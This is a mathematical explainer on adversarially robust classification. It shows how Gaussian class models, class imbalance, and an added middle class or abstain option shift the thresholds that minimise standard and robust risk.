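# The cost of a third class or an abstain option in adversarially robust classification

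## Standard risk, robust risk and the two-class case

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a row of medical measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. Adversarially robust classification deals with classifiers whose inputs an opponent may tamper with. Many classifiers that are very accurate on ordinary inputs make mistakes when someone adds a small, carefully chosen change, often one too faint for a person to notice. Some training methods make a classifier harder to fool, but they usually reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs and protect it only partially. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites an accuracy of over 99% without an opponent and 71% when the opponent may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a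 scale of 255.

Much of the theory behind this trade-off concerns two classes, but many real tasks have a third answer in between. A program that sorts product reviews into negative and positive may also have to recognise neutral ones, and a program that reads X-rays may pass a doubtful image to a radiologist. A third answer adds a boundary, and an adversary causes errors by pushing inputs across boundaries. How much damage the extra boundary allows depends on whether the third answer is a class or an abstention, and on how mistakes are counted.

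### Two ways to count mistakes

Write f for a classifier, x for an input (a list of numbers, and so a point in space) and y for its true class. The decision region of a class is the set of inputs to which f gives that class as its answer. Standard risk is the probability that f errs on a clean input, one that no adversary has changed:

R(f) = Pr{ f(x) ≠ y }

Standard accuracy is one minus this number.

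Now let an adversary in. The adversary knows the classifier, sees the input and its true class, and may add any change δ whose length is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Length here means the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Robust risk is the probability that at least one such change produces an error:

R(f, ε) = Pr{ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Robust accuracy is one minus robust risk. The adversary can leave the input unchanged, so robust risk is never lower than standard risk. The two are equal when the adversary's budget is zero.

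Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, put robust risk into a geometric form that makes it much easier to work with. For each class y, take the error region E(y), which holds every input to which f gives some answer other than y. An input of class y is in danger exactly when it lies in E(y) or within ε of it. So one enlarges each error region by ε in every direction, measures what fraction of that class falls inside, and adds up the results in proportion to the class shares:

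R(f, ε) = Σ Pr(y) · Pr{ x lies within ε of E(y), given class y }

Standard risk is the same sum without the enlargement. One can minimise it by choosing the most probable class at each point x separately, which gives the Bayes classifier. This method fails for robust risk because the answer at one point exposes every input of a different class within ε of that point to attack. The best answer at x therefore depends on the answers and the data nearby.

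In an example from Frank, the data lie on the line from −1 to 1. The negative class occupies the stretch from −1/4 to 1/4 and makes up a tenth of the data, and the positive class occupies the rest of the line. The Bayes classifier follows the true boundaries and never errs on a clean input. But an adversary that can move inputs by up to 0.2 can push every negative input more than 0.05 from the centre across a boundary, along with every positive input within 0.2 of one. By direct calculation, this gives the Bayes classifier a robust risk of 32%. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets the whole negative class wrong, but no adversary can change its answer, so its robust risk is only 10%. Frank proves that this constant classifier minimises robust risk once the adversary can move inputs by at least 1/8, even though it is wrong at the centre of the line, where the true class is certainly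 negative.

This robust optimum is not the only one. With a budget of 0.2, a classifier can answer "negative" between −0.05 and 0.05 and keep the same robust risk, because no positive input can reach that interval and an adversary can still cause an error on every negative input inside it. The standard risk drops from 10% to 8% (calculated from the densities in the example). Robust optima can therefore differ in standard risk, and Frank notes that choosing carefully among them softens the trade-off.

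### A class in the middle, or no answer at all

A third answer between two classes can mean two quite different things.

The zero class has its own share of the data. Its inputs lie between those of the negative and positive classes, and "zero" is the correct answer for them. A classifier that never answers "zero" gets that entire share wrong.

The abstain output, which many papers call "reject", names no class, and no input has it as its true label. It is useless if an abstention counts as an ordinary error. Assigning the abstain region to the negative class shrinks that class's error region and leaves the positive class's error region unchanged, so neither standard nor robust risk can increase. Abstaining is worthwhile only under a rule that penalizes it less than a wrong answer.

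A third class and an abstain option have the same geometry. When the classes lie along a line, the third answer fills a slab, the strip between two parallel boundaries, with the negative region on one side and the positive region on the other. An adversary can push inputs across either boundary, whereas a two-class classifier has only one. Inputs of the zero class belong in the slab, and an adversary does harm by pushing them out. If the slab is for abstaining, every input in it is really negative or positive, and an adversary does harm by pushing inputs into it or through it to the wrong side.

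A third symbol also appears in proofs about two-class problems. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) assigns ⊥ to every input from which the adversary can reach both answers. The classifier still gives one of two answers for every input, and ⊥ only marks the answers the adversary can change, so it is neither a third class nor an abstain option.

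### Two bell curves and one threshold

The trade-off between the two risks has an exact form in a simple setting. Inputs of the positive class follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance one in every direction, and inputs of the negative class follow the same distribution centred at −μ. The positive class makes up a share π of the data. The length of μ is m, so the two means lie 2m apart, and the budget ε is smaller than m.

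The Bayes classifier for this model looks only at where an input falls along the line through the two means. Call that position t, with zero at the midpoint. The classifier answers "positive" when t exceeds the threshold

c = q / (2m), where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

The quantity q is the log-odds of the negative class. It is zero when the classes have equal shares and positive when the positive class is rarer. When q is positive, the threshold is closer to the positive mean, so an input needs stronger evidence to be classified as positive.

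What does an adversary do to a classifier of this kind? A change of length ε shifts t by at most ε, and it achieves the full shift only if it points straight along the line. Any sideways movement is wasted effort. The problem therefore has one dimension, however many numbers describe each input. Against a positive input the adversary pushes left, and succeeds if t is at most c + ε. Against a negative input the adversary pushes right, and succeeds if t is at least c − ε. For any threshold c this gives

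R(f, ε) = π · Pr{ t ≤ c + ε, given positive } + (1 − π) · Pr{ t ≥ c − ε, given negative }

For a positive input, t is m plus noise. The chance that m plus noise falls below c + ε equals the chance that (m − ε) plus the same noise falls below c, so positive inputs under attack behave like clean inputs from a class with mean m − ε. Similarly, negative inputs under attack behave like clean inputs from a class with mean −(m − ε). The robust risk of a threshold is therefore its standard risk when each class mean is moved towards the other by ε.

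The best threshold follows at once. Replace m by m − ε in the Bayes formula:

c* = q / (2(m − ε))

The lowest robust risk is the Bayes risk of the squeezed problem:

π · Φ(c* − (m − ε)) + (1 − π) · Φ(−c* − (m − ε))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. This is the two-class theorem of Dobriban and colleagues, who also prove that no other kind of classifier does better than the best threshold classifier.

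One can also find this threshold by considering a slight shift of c to the right. Positive inputs at c + ε come within the adversary's range, and negative inputs at c − ε drop out of it. At the best threshold these two effects cancel, so the density of positives at c + ε must equal the density of negatives at c − ε, each weighted by its class share. Frank derives this boundary condition for one-dimensional problems in general. When ε = 0, both densities are evaluated at the same point, and the condition is the usual one for the Bayes classifier.

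The requirement that ε stay below m applies to every classifier in this model, because when the budget reaches m, the squeezed means meet and the inputs carry no usable information about the class. For equal shares, Frank shows that the two constant classifiers then become robust optima. The limit also matters for training, because learning algorithms usually minimise a smoother stand-in, often a convex loss, rather than the error count itself. Frank (2024) reports in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that minimising such a loss under attack is guaranteed to minimise robust risk only if the robust optimum is essentially unique. With two equally common Gaussian classes of equal variance, the optimum is essentially unique exactly when the budget is less than half the distance between the means.

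### Equal shares

If the two classes are equally common, q is zero and both formulas put the threshold at the midpoint. The same classifier therefore minimises both standard and robust risk at every budget below m.

With m = 1 and ε = 0.5, the midpoint classifier has a standard risk of 0.159 and a robust risk of 0.309 (calculated), so the adversary almost doubles the error rate. But no other classifier has a lower standard risk or a lower robust risk, so there is no trade-off here. A trade-off exists only when lowering robust risk means accepting a higher standard risk.

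Bhagoji and colleagues settled the case of two equally common Gaussian classes before the work of Dobriban and colleagues. They proved in 2019 that linear classifiers are optimal in this case for a wide range of adversaries. To do so, they paired inputs from opposite classes. If the adversary can turn both members of a pair into the same point, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The best possible pairing therefore gives a lower bound on robust risk, and a linear classifier attains it.

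Their analysis also shows that the absence of a trade-off depends on the adversary's notion of distance matching the shape of the noise, as ℓ2 distance matches noise that is equal in all directions. Suppose instead that the adversary may change every coordinate by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ budget), and that the mean of the positive class is 2 in one coordinate and 0.4 in another. The adversary can remove all the signal from the weaker coordinate, so the robust optimum ignores it. The Bayes classifier uses it because it helps a little on clean inputs. The result is a trade-off, even with equal class shares. The Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 2.1% and a robust risk of 7.3%, against 2.3% and 6.7% for the robust optimum (calculated from the general formula).

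Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, summarised the equal-shares result in one number, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio. It measures the distance between the two means, in units of the noise, after the worst possible attack has moved them closer together. For ℓ2 attacks and unit variance it equals 2(m − ε), and the lowest robust risk is Φ(−(m − ε)). They use it to compare two problems whose means are equally far apart, one with the difference spread over all coordinates and the other with it concentrated in one. Under the same ℓ∞ budget, the best possible robust risk is one half in the spread-out problem and close to zero in the concentrated one when there are many coordinates. They mainly study how many training examples a learner needs, which increases as the ratio gets smaller.

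### Unequal shares

When the shares differ, q is nonzero, and the robust threshold lies m/(m − ε) times as far from the midpoint as the Bayes threshold. Dobriban and colleagues conclude that no classifier minimises both risks. More data, more computing power or a larger neural network would not change this, because the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the distribution and places no limit on the kind of classifier.

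The paper plots an example with a mean of length 1, a positive-class share of 0.2, and a budget of 0.5. The figures in the table come from a new calculation with the theorem's formulas. Each "error" column gives the probability of a mistake within one class.

| Threshold | Standard risk | Robust risk | Standard error, positives | Robust error, positives | Standard error, negatives | Robust error, negatives |
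|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| 0.693 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 | 0.379 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 0.116 |
| 1.000 | 0.118 | 0.192 | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| 1.386 (robust optimum) | 0.137 | 0.186 | 0.650 | 0.812 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| None: always "negative" | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The log-odds q is ln 4, or 1.386, and the Bayes threshold is half of that, 0.693. Squeezing the means to ±0.5 doubles the threshold to 1.386. This increase raises standard risk by about 2.5 percentage points and lowers robust risk by about 2.2.

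Minimising robust risk moves the threshold towards the rare class because the move protects more inputs than it exposes. When the threshold moves slightly right from its Bayes value, positive inputs at 1.193 become vulnerable and negative inputs at 0.193 become safe. Weighted by class share, the density of negatives at 0.193 is exactly twice the density of positives at 1.193, so at first the move protects two inputs for every one it exposes. Robust risk keeps falling as the threshold moves right, until the two weighted densities are equal. With equal class shares, the Bayes threshold is at the midpoint and the two densities already match by symmetry, so moving the threshold does not reduce robust risk.

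In effect, the adversary exaggerates the class imbalance. One input in five is positive, but the robust threshold of 1.386 is the one a Bayes classifier would use with no adversary if only one in seventeen were.

Only thresholds between 0.693 and 1.386 are worth considering, since both risks get worse outside that range. A threshold of 1 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in robust risk with a quarter of the full increase in standard risk. Moving from there to the robust optimum achieves the last quarter of the reduction but adds the other three quarters of the increase, so someone who cares about both risks would probably stop short of it. Dobriban and colleagues extend the theorem to weighted combinations of the two risks, for which the best threshold differs from the robust one.

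The bottom row of the table shows that a classifier that labels everything negative has a robust risk of 0.2, which is lower than that of the Bayes classifier. The robust optimum's risk is only 1.4 percentage points lower still. As the budget approaches m, the optimum gets closer to this constant rule. At ε = 0.9 the formula places the threshold at 6.93, almost six standard deviations beyond the positive mean, and the classifier practically never labels an input positive.

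Dobriban and colleagues describe the trade-off as growing with class imbalance, and the formulas show this for moderate imbalance. If the positive share in the example is 0.4 instead of 0.2, moving to the robust threshold lowers standard accuracy by less than half a percentage point (calculated). But the loss cannot exceed the share of the rare class. The always-negative rule has a robust risk equal to that share, so the robust optimum's robust risk can be no higher, and its standard risk is lower still. With a positive share of 0.01, standard accuracy therefore falls by less than one percentage point. Overall accuracy can barely change even when the effect within the rare class is drastic.

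In the table, the robust optimum misclassifies 65% of clean positives, up from 38%, and leaves 81% of positives open to attack, up from 58%. Only the negative class gains. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern for a closely related pair of Gaussian classes. There the standard and robust errors of the rare class both rise steadily with the imbalance, and adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked inputs, makes the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. Minimising an average error has this effect when one class dominates the average.

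*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) proposes a way to protect the rare class. It traces the effect of imbalance to the classifier's bias term, the constant that sets its threshold, and uses a different perturbation size for each class during training to bring the bias back to zero. In the worked example, zero bias puts the threshold at the midpoint, so both classes have the same error rate and the rare class does far better than before. But the overall robust risk is 0.309, compared with 0.186 at the optimum. In this model, treating the classes equally and minimizing robust risk require different thresholds.

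It is less certain how far the conflict extends to real data. In the model, noise is equal in every direction and the adversary can push inputs directly along the one direction that separates the classes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) repeats the finding that imbalance can prevent one classifier from minimising both risks, but also cites a 2024 result by Javanmard and Mehrabi. They showed that a classifier can come close to optimal standard and robust accuracy at once if the inputs have a low-dimensional latent structure, meaning that a few hidden factors govern many measurements.

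## How the best thresholds change when a middle class is added

With two classes, an adversary shifts the best threshold between them. Adding a middle class creates a second threshold, but at some class shares and adversary budgets, the classifier with the lowest robust risk never predicts the middle class, even where that class is the most probable. Dobriban and colleagues worked out when this happens for three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line.

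### The three-class model

As in the two-class model, the noise has variance one in every direction. Let t be an input's position along the line through the means, now measured from the centre of the zero class. The negative class has its mean at λ− < 0, and the positive class at λ+ > 0. The class shares π−, π0 and π+ add up to one.

A linear interval classifier cuts this line at two thresholds, c− and c+, with c− no greater than c+:

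- "negative" if t ≤ c−
- "zero" if c− < t < c+
- "positive" if t ≥ c+

When c− = c+ the slab between them is empty, and the classifier only ever answers "negative" or "positive".

The Bayes classifier has this form. It answers "positive" where the positive class is more probable than both of the others, so its upper threshold is the larger of two crossing points:

c+ = max{ λ+/2 + ln(π0/π+)/λ+ , (λ+ + λ−)/2 + ln(π−/π+)/(λ+ − λ−) }

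At the first crossing point the positive class overtakes the zero class, and at the second it overtakes the negative class. The lower threshold mirrors this:

c− = min{ λ−/2 − ln(π0/π−)/|λ−| , (λ+ + λ−)/2 + ln(π−/π+)/(λ+ − λ−) }

If the zero class is rare enough, it is not the most probable class anywhere on the line. Both thresholds then equal the point where the negative and positive classes are equally probable, and the slab between the thresholds is empty. So even without an adversary, the best classifier may never predict a class that occurs in the data.

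Dobriban and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the negative, zero and positive classes have shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. With the outer means at −1 and 1, the Bayes slab, where the zero class is the most probable, runs from −0.35 to 0.35 (calculated).

### Why a narrow slab is worse than none

Suppose the adversary has a budget of 0.4 in this example. Every zero-class input inside the slab is within 0.35 of a threshold, so the adversary can push it out. The classifier therefore gets the whole zero class wrong under attack, as it would with no slab.

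The slab also makes the outer classes less robust. A positive input stays correctly classified under attack only if it lies more than ε to the right of c+, and a negative input only if it lies more than ε to the left of c−. Moving the thresholds together lets more inputs from both outer classes meet these conditions. It doesn't increase the zero class's robust error, since none of that class's inputs stayed correctly classified under attack anyway. Closing the slab at the centre lowers the robust risk from 0.580 to 0.492 (calculated).

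The same reasoning applies to any slab of width 2ε or less. For a general pair of thresholds the robust risk is

R(c−, c+) = π− · Pr{ t > c− − ε, given negative } + π+ · Pr{ t < c+ + ε, given positive } + π0 · Pr{ t ≤ c− + ε or t ≥ c+ − ε, given zero }

This formula assumes that the classifier measures inputs along the line through the means, which is the best direction. Along any other direction, the zero class has the same distribution but the outer means are closer to it, so the adversary can get more outer inputs misclassified.

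When the slab is at most 2ε wide, the two conditions in the last term cover the whole line, so that term equals π0 whatever the thresholds are. The other two terms fall as c− rises and as c+ falls. The best choice is therefore to bring the thresholds together, which leaves a two-class problem between the negative and positive classes. The two-class theorem gives the best common threshold:

c = (λ+ + λ−)/2 + ln(π−/π+) / (λ+ − λ− − 2ε)

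This is the "ignore" candidate. To write its risk, let R*(m, π) be the lowest robust risk in a two-class problem whose means are 2m apart and whose positive share is π, at the given budget. The ignore candidate has robust risk

π0 + (π+ + π−) · R*( (λ+ − λ−)/2, π+/(π+ + π−) )

The first term is the entire zero class, which this classifier always gets wrong.

### Why a wide slab splits the problem in two

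If the slab is wider than 2ε, it has a protected core: the inputs more than ε from both thresholds. A zero-class input outside the core is within reach of one threshold or beyond it, but no input is in that position with respect to both thresholds at once. The last term of the robust risk therefore breaks into two separate probabilities, one for each side:

R(c−, c+) = [ π− · Pr{ t > c− − ε, given negative } + π0 · Pr{ t ≤ c− + ε, given zero } ] + [ π+ · Pr{ t < c+ + ε, given positive } + π0 · Pr{ t ≥ c+ − ε, given zero } ]

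The first bracket involves only the lower threshold and the second only the upper one. Each bracket is the robust risk of a two-class problem, apart from a constant factor. Applying the two-class theorem to each side gives the "separate" candidate:

c+ = λ+/2 + ln(π0/π+) / (λ+ − 2ε)

c− = λ−/2 − ln(π0/π−) / (|λ−| − 2ε)

Its robust risk is

(π+ + π0) · R*( λ+/2, π+/(π+ + π0) ) + (π− + π0) · R*( |λ−|/2, π−/(π− + π0) )

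Both terms include the zero class, but they don't count any error twice, because one covers inputs that end up on the positive side and the other covers those that end up on the negative side.

These formulas hold only when ε is less than half of each gap between neighbouring means, which is the two-class limit applied on each side of the zero class. The middle class makes the problem more fragile. With outer means at −1 and 1, a two-class problem stays solvable for ε up to 1, but a classifier can keep all three answers only for ε below 0.5.

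An adversary also makes the best thresholds more sensitive to differences in class share. Compared with the Bayes formulas, the log-ratio between the outer classes is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε/(λ+ − λ−)), and the log-ratio between the zero class and a neighbour by 1/(1 − 2ε/|λ±|). With outer means at −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.4, these factors are 1.67 and 5, so a modest difference in share between the zero class and its neighbour can move a threshold a long way.

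### The cutoff between the two candidates

The separate candidate is valid only if its thresholds really are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise the split into two problems fails. Dobriban and colleagues express the condition with two ratios:

α = π0 / √(π− π+)

γ = √(π+ / π−)

The ratio α compares the zero class with the geometric mean of the outer classes, and γ measures how unequal the outer classes are. The separate candidate's slab is wider than 2ε exactly when α exceeds a lower limit ᾱ:

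ᾱ = exp{ −(λ+ − 2ε)(|λ−| − 2ε)/2 − (λ+ + λ−)/(λ+ − λ− − 4ε) · ln γ }

When the outer means are equally far from the centre, the second part of the exponent is zero, so γ does not affect the limit. If the distances differ, the zero class satisfies the limit more easily when the nearer outer class is the rarer one.

When α is at or below ᾱ, the best slab of width at least 2ε is exactly 2ε wide. A slab of that width protects no points, so the ignore candidate is better.

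Above ᾱ, we have to compare the risks of the two candidates. Dividing every share by √(π− π+) gives the negative, zero and positive classes weights 1/γ, α and γ, so raising α adds zero-class inputs without changing the outer weights. Let Δ(α) be the risk of the separate candidate minus the risk of the ignore candidate, in these units.

Each added unit of zero-class weight raises the ignore candidate's risk by one full unit, because that classifier gets every zero-class input wrong. It raises the separate candidate's risk only by the fraction of zero-class inputs that fail under attack. The thresholds of the separate candidate also shift as α grows, but they are already at their best values, so a small shift has no first-order effect on the risk. The slope of Δ is therefore

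Δ′(α) = −Pr{ a zero-class input survives the attack }

which is always negative. The slab also widens as α grows, so more zero-class inputs survive and the slope becomes steeper. Δ starts at zero or above when α = ᾱ and falls at an increasing rate, so it crosses zero exactly once. The crossing point is the cutoff α*, the solution of

(γ + 1/γ) · R*( (λ+ − λ−)/2, γ/(γ + 1/γ) ) + α = (γ + α) · R*( λ+/2, γ/(γ + α) ) + (1/γ + α) · R*( |λ−|/2, (1/γ)/(1/γ + α) )

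The left side of the equation is the scaled risk of ignoring the zero class, and the right side is the scaled risk of separating the outer classes. With an adversary, one normally has to solve the equation numerically, which is easy because it has only one solution above ᾱ.

These steps give the three-class theorem. If π0 is at most α*√(π− π+), the best linear interval classifier never predicts the zero class. If π0 is larger, the best one sometimes predicts the zero class, and its negative and positive regions are more than 2ε apart. The theorem covers only linear interval classifiers and doesn't establish whether a rule of another shape could do better.

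### Why the thresholds jump

Without an adversary, 2ε is zero. At α = ᾱ the separate candidate's slab has zero width, so it is the same classifier as the ignore candidate and has the same risk. The cutoff therefore equals ᾱ, and the slab widens gradually from zero as α rises past it.

In the symmetric case, with outer means at −λ and λ, this gives

α* = exp(−λ²/2)

At the centre of the line, the density of each outer class is exp(−λ²/2) times that of the zero class. When the outer classes are equally common, the zero class is the most probable answer there if the ratio of its share to that of either outer class exceeds exp(−λ²/2). This cutoff is 0.607 for λ = 1 and 0.011 for λ = 3.

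With an adversary, the separate candidate's slab at α = ᾱ is exactly 2ε wide. This slab protects no zero-class inputs and exposes some outer-class inputs to attack, so the separate candidate is strictly worse than the ignore candidate. The zero class must be more common for the separate candidate to be better, and by then its slab is wider than 2ε. At the cutoff, the optimal slab width therefore jumps from zero to that larger value, and no width in between is ever optimal.

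The table below shows the size of the jump when the outer classes are equally common and have means −1 and 1. The figures come from solving the theorem's equation numerically.

| Budget ε | Lower limit ᾱ | Cutoff α* | Zero-class share at the cutoff | Slab width needed to protect anyone (2ε) | Slab width just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 23.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.726 | 1.031 | 34.0% | 0.2 | 1.08 |
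| 0.2 | 0.835 | 1.271 | 38.9% | 0.4 | 1.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.923 | 1.416 | 41.5% | 0.6 | 2.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.980 | 1.445 | 42.0% | 0.8 | 4.68 |

A budget of 0.1 raises the share that the zero class needs from 23% to 34%. In the example with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%, the robust optimum therefore drops the zero class at this budget, although the Bayes slab is 0.69 wide and an attack can completely defeat only slabs of width 0.2 or less. A slab must be wider than 2ε to be worthwhile, but it must also keep enough zero-class inputs correctly classified under attack to outweigh the outer inputs it exposes to error.

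The cutoff depends heavily on the distance between the classes. With means only one standard deviation apart, the classes overlap so much that even a well-placed slab captures few zero-class inputs that could not plausibly belong to an outer class. If the outer means move out to −3 and 3, a budget of 0.4 raises the cutoff from a zero-class share of 0.6% without an adversary to about 9% (calculated). This relative increase is larger than with the closer means, but the best classifier still predicts a middle class of ordinary size.

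The jump also means that a trade-off can occur with three equally common classes, which is impossible with two. When the three classes are equally common, all the log-ratios in the separate candidate are zero, so its thresholds stay at the Bayes positions, halfway between neighbouring means, whatever the budget. But the ignore candidate has the lower robust risk once the budget passes about 0.09 with outer means at −1 and 1, or about 0.85 with outer means at −3 and 3 (calculated). Beyond those budgets, no linear interval classifier minimises both standard and robust risk.

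One number in the paper conflicts with this. For three equally common classes at −1, 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.3, Dobriban and colleagues give about 0.56 as the robust risk of the best linear interval classifier. That is the risk of the separate candidate. A single threshold at zero has a lower robust risk, 0.495 (calculated), and is the best classifier according to the theorem. The 0.56 therefore looks like an error in the example that doesn't affect the theorem.

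### A change of a hundredth of a percentage point

To illustrate the jump, Dobriban and colleagues plot robust risk for every pair of thresholds in two problems that differ only in the zero-class share, which is 42.00% in one and 42.01% in the other. In both, the outer means are −1 and 1, the budget is 0.4, and γ is 1.2, which makes the positive class 1.44 times as common as the negative one.

The formulas give the thresholds (calculated):

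| Classifier | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Slab width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, at either share | −1.07 | 0.70 | 1.77 |
| Robust optimum, zero-class share 42.00% | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Robust optimum, zero-class share 42.01% | −3.35 | 1.52 | 4.87 |

The Bayes classifier barely changes between the two problems, but the optimal robust classifier goes from never predicting "zero" to predicting it across a band almost five standard deviations wide. The upper threshold lies beyond the positive mean, and the lower one is more than two standard deviations beyond the negative mean, so the classifier correctly classifies fewer than 1% of clean negative inputs. The thresholds are this extreme because the adversary magnifies the log-ratios fivefold.

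In both plots the risk surface has two low points, one where the thresholds coincide and one where they are far apart, with the line c+ − c− = 2ε between them. The small change in share changes which one is lower, but both have a robust risk of about 0.574. Choosing the wrong one near the cutoff therefore barely increases robust risk, but it produces a very different classifier on clean inputs.

Near the cutoff, it is hard to tell which candidate is better, because the class shares have to be estimated from data. Estimating a 42% share with a standard error of a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 24 million labelled inputs (calculated). A training method that adjusts the thresholds in small steps may also stop at the low point nearest to where it started, because reaching the other one means passing through slabs with a higher risk.

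Dobriban and colleagues expect similar jumps in other multi-class problems because of a general property of robust risk. If a decision region contains no ball of radius ε, an adversary can move any point in it outside the region, so giving the region to another class cannot raise the robust risk. A region worth keeping must therefore have a minimum size, and it cannot shrink smoothly to nothing as its class becomes rarer. It remains open how often this produces a visible jump in real problems, since their exact calculation covers only Gaussian classes on a line.

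### Larger budgets

Dobriban and colleagues prove that once the budget reaches half the smaller gap between neighbouring means, no linear interval classifier has a lower robust risk than the best of three two-class rules: negative against positive, zero against positive, and negative against zero. Each rule misclassifies every example from the class it leaves out.

The proof again treats narrow and wide slabs separately. A slab of width 2ε or less should be closed, as before, which leaves a choice between negative and positive. For a wide slab, suppose the positive mean is the one within 2ε of the zero class. The adversary can then shift the positive and zero classes toward each other until their means meet or cross, so an upper threshold no longer usefully separates them. Removing that threshold and assigning everything above c− to the more common of the two classes is at least as good.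 The classifier then chooses between negative and zero if the zero class is more common, and between negative and positive otherwise.

The best rule may drop an outer class instead of the middle one. Suppose the means are −3, 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.6, which is more than half the gap between the zero and positive classes. With equal shares, the lowest robust risk is 0.387 for a negative-against-positive rule and 0.456 for a negative-against-zero rule (calculated). Dropping the zero class is better because the positive mean is farther from the negative mean, which makes those two classes easier to separate under attack. If the zero class were common enough, dropping the positive class would be better.

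In the symmetric problem with means at −1, 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 closes both gaps. If the outer classes are equally common, the best classifier then switches from never answering "zero" to always answering it once the zero class's share passes about 41% (calculated). This is the limit of the pattern in the first table, where the slab just above the cutoff grows with the budget until it covers almost the whole line.

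### Adversaries that change every coordinate

The results carry over in part to ℓ∞ adversaries, which may change each coordinate of the input by up to ε. Dobriban and colleagues treat the symmetric case, with class means at −μ, 0 and μ. If μ has only one nonzero coordinate, the theorem holds unchanged along that coordinate, including the cutoff and the jump. If μ has several, the best linear interval classifier is again one of two candidates. The candidate that ignores the zero class takes its weights from μ, with each coordinate shrunk towards zero by ε and any coordinate smaller than ε discarded. The candidate that keeps the zero class shrinks each coordinate by 2ε instead, because neighbouring means are only half as far apart as the outer ones. This result requires ε to be less than half the largest coordinate of μ, and it gives no simple cutoff, so one has to compare the two risks directly.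 If μ = (2, 0.5) and ε = 0.3, ignoring the zero class gives weights of 1.7 and 0.2, while keeping it gives 1.4 and 0, so a small change in class shares can also determine whether the classifier uses the second coordinate.

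## Whether another kind of classifier could do better

The three-class theorem compares only linear interval classifiers. A classifier with curved boundaries, or with a "zero" region in several pieces, might have a lower robust risk. Dobriban and colleagues prove that no such alternative beats a single threshold when there are two classes. For three classes, they prove that the best linear interval classifier is also the best in a much larger family, and that no classifier beats it when the zero class is rare enough. They conjecture the general case, which an elementary argument from outside their paper appears to settle.

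### Why one threshold is enough for two classes

The two-class proof starts from an arbitrary classifier and builds a threshold classifier that is at least as good. It uses two facts about Gaussian distributions.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, half-spaces gain the least probability, among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, when enlarged by ε in every direction. For example, with a standard Gaussian on a line and ε = 0.5, the set of points below zero grows from 50% of the probability to 69%. A central interval that holds 50% grows to 76%, and a pair of outer tails that together hold 50% grows to 86% (calculated).

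This matters for robust risk, which measures error regions after enlarging them by ε. The "negative" region of a classifier is the error region for positive inputs. Replacing it with a half-space t ≤ c that has the same probability under the positive class leaves the share of clean positives in error unchanged and cannot increase the share open to attack. Replacing the "positive" region with a half-space t ≥ d that has the same probability under the negative class does the same for negatives.

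c must also be at least d, or the inputs between them would get no answer. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, guarantees this. It states that the best way to tell two known distributions apart is to compare how probable each makes the observed input. For these Gaussians, it means that the half-space t ≤ c holds more of the negative class than any other region with the same share of the positive class.

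So t ≤ c holds at least as much of the negative class as the original "negative" region did, and t ≥ d holds exactly as much of it as the original "positive" region did. The original regions together held the whole negative class, so the shares of the two half-spaces add up to at least one, and the half-spaces must meet or overlap. Any threshold where they do gives a classifier that does at least as well on both classes, with or without an attack.

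Suppose the means are −1 and 1, the budget is 0.5, and a classifier answers "positive" only between 0 and 2. The construction gives c = 0.525 and d = 0.006, so any threshold between them works. Replacing the classifier with a threshold of 0.25 lowers the robust error from 62% to 40% on positives and from 31% to 23% on negatives (calculated). Because c and d do not depend on the budget, the same replacement works for every budget below the limit.

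Dobriban and colleagues also examine how much a nearly optimal classifier can differ from a threshold. For data on a line and decision regions made of intervals wider than 2ε, they show that the robust risk exceeds the Bayes risk by at least a multiple of the squared distance between the regions and half-lines. Distance here means the probability of the points that would have to change sides. A deep network can produce very complicated regions, but in this model its robust risk can be close to the Bayes risk only if its regions are close to half-lines. The bound is loose because even the best robust classifier has a robust risk above the Bayes risk, and the proof leaves a constant unspecified.

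### Ignore/separate classifiers

With three classes, the same tools work for what Dobriban and colleagues call ignore/separate classifiers. A classifier is in this family if it never predicts "zero", or if every point of its negative region is more than 2ε from every point of its positive region. The boundaries may have any shape. The best linear interval classifier is always in the family, because its slab is either empty or wider than 2ε.

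For any ignore/separate classifier f, we can choose c− so that the half-space t ≤ c− contains the same share of the negative class as f's negative region, and c+ so that the half-space t ≥ c+ contains the same share of the positive class as f's positive region. These thresholds define a linear interval classifier if c− ≤ c+.

We can use the Neyman–Pearson lemma again to show that the half-spaces t ≤ c− and t ≥ c+ do not overlap. Among regions that contain the same share of the negative class, t ≤ c− contains the smallest share of the zero class, and the same holds for t ≥ c+ and the positive class. The negative and positive regions of f do not overlap, so their shares of the zero class add up to at most one, and so do those of the half-spaces. If c− were greater than c+, the half-spaces would overlap and cover the whole line, so their shares of the zero class would add up to more than one.

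For the negative and positive classes, the isoperimetric argument is the same as before. Each error region of the new classifier is a half-space with the same probability as the corresponding error region of f, so its probability grows no more than that of f's region when both are enlarged by the same distance.

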